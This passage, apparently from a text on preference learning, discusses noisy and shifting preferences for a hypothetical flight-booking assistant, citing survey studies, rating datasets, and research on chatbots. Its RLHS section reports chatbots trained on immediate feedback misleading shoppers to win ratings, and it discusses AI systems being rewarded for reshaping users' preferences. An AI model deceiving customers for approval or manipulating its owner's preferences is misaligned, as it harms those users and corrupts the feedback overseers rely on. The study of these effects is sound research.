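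| Study | People | Time between surveys | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mørkbak and Olsen, apples | 25 | 2 weeks | 79% | 0.62 |
| Xie and colleagues, health, China | 162 | 2 weeks | 76% | 0.53 |
| Gamper and colleagues, health, Germany | 300 | 4–6 weeks | 80% | 0.61 |
| Gamper and colleagues, health, France | 305 | 4–6 weeks | 71% | 0.41 |

These figures don't show that preferences changed. Under the logit model, someone who picks an option with probability P, and whose preferences never change, gives the same answer twice with probability

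P² + (1 − P)²

For flights A and B, where P is 79%, the chance of giving the same answer twice is only 67%. In the fixed survey design described earlier, it is 92% for the easiest question and 51% for the hardest. With two options, we would expect an agreement rate of 79% from someone who picks their favourite 88% of the time. The apple study fits this account, because people repeated their choices more often when the model estimated a larger difference between the options. The average weights also didn't differ detectably between the two rounds, although 25 people are too few to reveal a small change.

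Repeated questions can also show what the random part of utility consists of. In the flight example, it included both the owner's mood and a bad memory of the airline. The mood will probably have changed by the next time the assistant asks, but the bad memory will remain. If the model gives flight A a 79% chance of being chosen and the owner rejects it five times out of five, the assistant should look for a missing attribute instead of assuming the owner is inconsistent.

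Random errors in people's answers can bias even average results. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, by Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and closely reproduced the published results. It also found that a large share of the variation in answers was effectively random, and it offers a correction. For example, if people accidentally pick the wrong option 15% of the time, they will give the same answer twice about 75% of the time, and a feature that really raises an option's share by 20 percentage points will appear to raise it by only 14.

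People seem to repeat their choices more consistently than the amounts they would pay. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked twice whether they would have a test. Of those who named a price both times, only a third named the same price.

Agreement is often lower after longer gaps between surveys. *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay*, an environmental survey, found 57% agreement after a year. But time may not be the main reason, since a health study that Mørkbak and Olsen review found 75% to 87% agreement over four months. People may have clearer views about their health than about landscapes. Published figures may also be too high, because *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* found that people who agreed to take a second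 survey had been more consistent in the first one.

Preferences for some products seem to change within months. Meeran, Jahanbin and colleagues surveyed the same 161 people in March, June and September 2014 for *When do changes in consumer preferences make forecasts from choice-based conjoint models unreliable?* (2017). Forecasts changed most for mobile phones and least for fan heaters. Among the phone attributes, the weight on a price below £150 barely changed (from 1.02 to 1.14), while the weight on the Apple brand, compared with a generic one, rose from 0.77 to 1.73. If travel preferences change similarly, an assistant should recheck its owner's views on particular airlines more often than their views on layovers.

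### Kidney allocation over several sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 cases. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled.

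On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were evenly split, when they used more features, and when they took longer to decide. The apple buyers who took longer were also less consistent, so a slow answer may be a useful sign that two options are close.

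Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They compared people whose answers and models were both relatively stable with people for whom neither was. When they trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model had a higher error rate for both groups.

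Some of the gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, nobody can predict more than 80% of their answers. But predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more questions separated the training data from the test, which constant noise would not cause.

The more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been getting tired, as people do in long surveys, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which it is from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

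These results are weak evidence of how often an owner would change their mind about layovers. The participants were laypeople who had probably never allocated a kidney, nobody carried out their decisions, and they couldn't learn from the consequences. An owner, by contrast, has been through layovers before and will experience the next one. The finding that close decisions are less stable seems more likely to apply to owners too, since it also appeared with apples that people had to pay for. The study is most relevant to an assistant that makes decisions affecting other people, such as which of two colleagues gets the last free appointment.

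### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar contradictions in the data that developers use to train language models. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same response to the same message at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four classes:

| Class | One person's ratings of the same response | Cases | What to do with such answers |
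|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude them or give them less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms one on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task or the reading went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
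| Genuine preference, though not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use them for training |

The counts cover only contradictory ratings, so they don't mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment of which content could give anyone a preference. They classified every contradiction about a routine exchange as a non-attitude, but some may have been context effects. PRISM's participants rated up to four responses together, so they might reasonably have given a plain greeting a lower score when it appeared beside three warmer ones.

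A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of nearly the same request. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Inconsistent raters also rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

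The new verdicts may not be better, since removing people at random would also flip some close votes. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters produces better reward models.

One objection is that random utility models already allow for inconsistency, and analysts can give each rater a separate noise level. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the logit model records a modest preference for A, with a utility gap of 1.1, and training on that answer seems reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that such models do not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

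For an assistant with one owner, random answers from indifference are less of a problem than answers that depend on wording. If the owner answers at random because they have no preference between two flights, the model will treat them as indifferent, and the assistant can book either one. But suppose the owner always refuses both "save $60 by waiting an hour longer" and "pay $60 to wait an hour less". The first refusal implies that an hour is worth more than $60 to them, and the second that it is worth less. If the assistant uses both wordings equally often and doesn't record which one it used, it will conclude that the owner values an hour at exactly $60 and is very inconsistent, even though they answer each wording the same way every time.

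Adding a term for wording would reveal the pattern, just as a term for list position did in the audit of shopping agents. An owner presumably wants list position to have no effect, but neither of these wordings is neutral. The model can measure the difference between them, but that doesn't show which answer the assistant should act on.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

An owner may be a better judge of a flight after taking it than after reading about it. The assistant can also influence a rating given at booking, because the owner relies on its description to predict what the flight will be like. For example, the owner may rate the flight highly that day if the assistant calls a four-hour layover "a relaxed connection".

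Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with shopping chatbots. They trained one version of a small language model on feedback from simulated customers straight after the conversation. For the other version, a larger model simulated what the customer bought and whether it met their needs before giving feedback. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had said about the product, so the chatbot couldn't gain by making false promises.

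The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (out of 5) | Rating after (out of 5) | Regret | Utility |
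|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The first ratings were almost identical, so no one could have told from them that one chatbot was misleading its customers.

In this experiment the researchers set the requirement, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact. A layover is harder to judge afterwards. An owner whose flight was delayed by a storm may give a good booking a bad rating, and never finds out what the other flight would have been like. The assistant could ask whether the owner would accept a four-hour layover again to save $100, instead of asking how the trip went. This is a choice between two options, so the answer can go into the same model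 as the owner's other choices.

### Noise, a change of mind and the assistant's influence

Suppose an owner chose the shorter layover in January and the cheaper flight in July, at the same prices. To help tell whether the owner's preferences changed or their answers are noisy, the assistant can repeat some questions soon and others much later. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* retested people only minutes apart on life values, which usually take years to change, so that differences between answers would reflect the survey method. If the owner contradicts themselves as often within a week as across six months, noise is enough to explain the different choices. If their answers agree within January and within July but not between the two months, their preferences have probably changed.

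Testing whether a preference has changed by repeating one question would take too many answers. If the owner picks the shorter layover 79% of the time in January and 50% of the time in July, the assistant needs about 40 answers in each month for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It should combine answers to different questions about layovers, and use other owners' data to estimate how quickly such preferences usually change.

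In the shrinkage example, the variance of the estimate after twenty choices was 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a new owner. If drift in an owner's aversion to layovers adds 0.01 to the variance each month, the variance will reach 0.23 after a year without new answers, and the assistant would then know little more about this owner than about a new one.

Asking the owner whether they have changed their mind is not enough, because 68% of people in the apple study didn't know whether their answers had changed. Asking for a reason is more useful. If an owner now refuses early flights because they have a baby, their circumstances have clearly changed.

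The assistant may also have caused a change in someone's answers. The standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions treats the reward function as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends that model so that an action can change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world. The paper shows that existing training methods may then reward an AI system for influencing people in questionable ways.

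Suppose the assistant keeps booking flights that save $100 but add three hours of layover. The owner would pay $50 to avoid an hour of waiting, so each booking leaves them $50 worse off. After a year, they are used to waiting and would pay only $30 to avoid an hour, so by their new preferences each booking leaves them $10 better off. An assistant scored on its owner's current preferences would get credit for having changed them. Feedback after the trip corrects false expectations about a flight, but it wouldn't expose this change, because the owner judges the trip by their new preferences and is satisfied.

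To detect such influence, developers need to know how owners' preferences would have changed without it. One model is a dental trial in which van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024, *Stability of Willingness to Pay*) asked 909 patients what they would pay for a scale and polish, once before the trial and then every year for three years. The trial randomly assigned patients to different frequencies of treatment, so the researchers could test whether more frequent treatment changed what people would pay.

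The developers of an assistant could do the same by having it recommend a flight to a random half of new owners and show the other half an unranked list of flights. Both groups would answer the same questions at the start and six months later, on a form without the assistant's descriptions. If the groups' answers diverged by more than chance would explain, the recommendations caused the difference. This would show the average effect across owners, but not whether the assistant had changed any particular owner's answers.

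Even if owners knew that the assistant had changed their preferences, they might not want the old ones back. Someone who discovered a good airport lounge during a long layover may be glad of the change, while someone who just gave up complaining may not be. The assistant could show owners their January and July answers side by side and ask which to use for the next booking.
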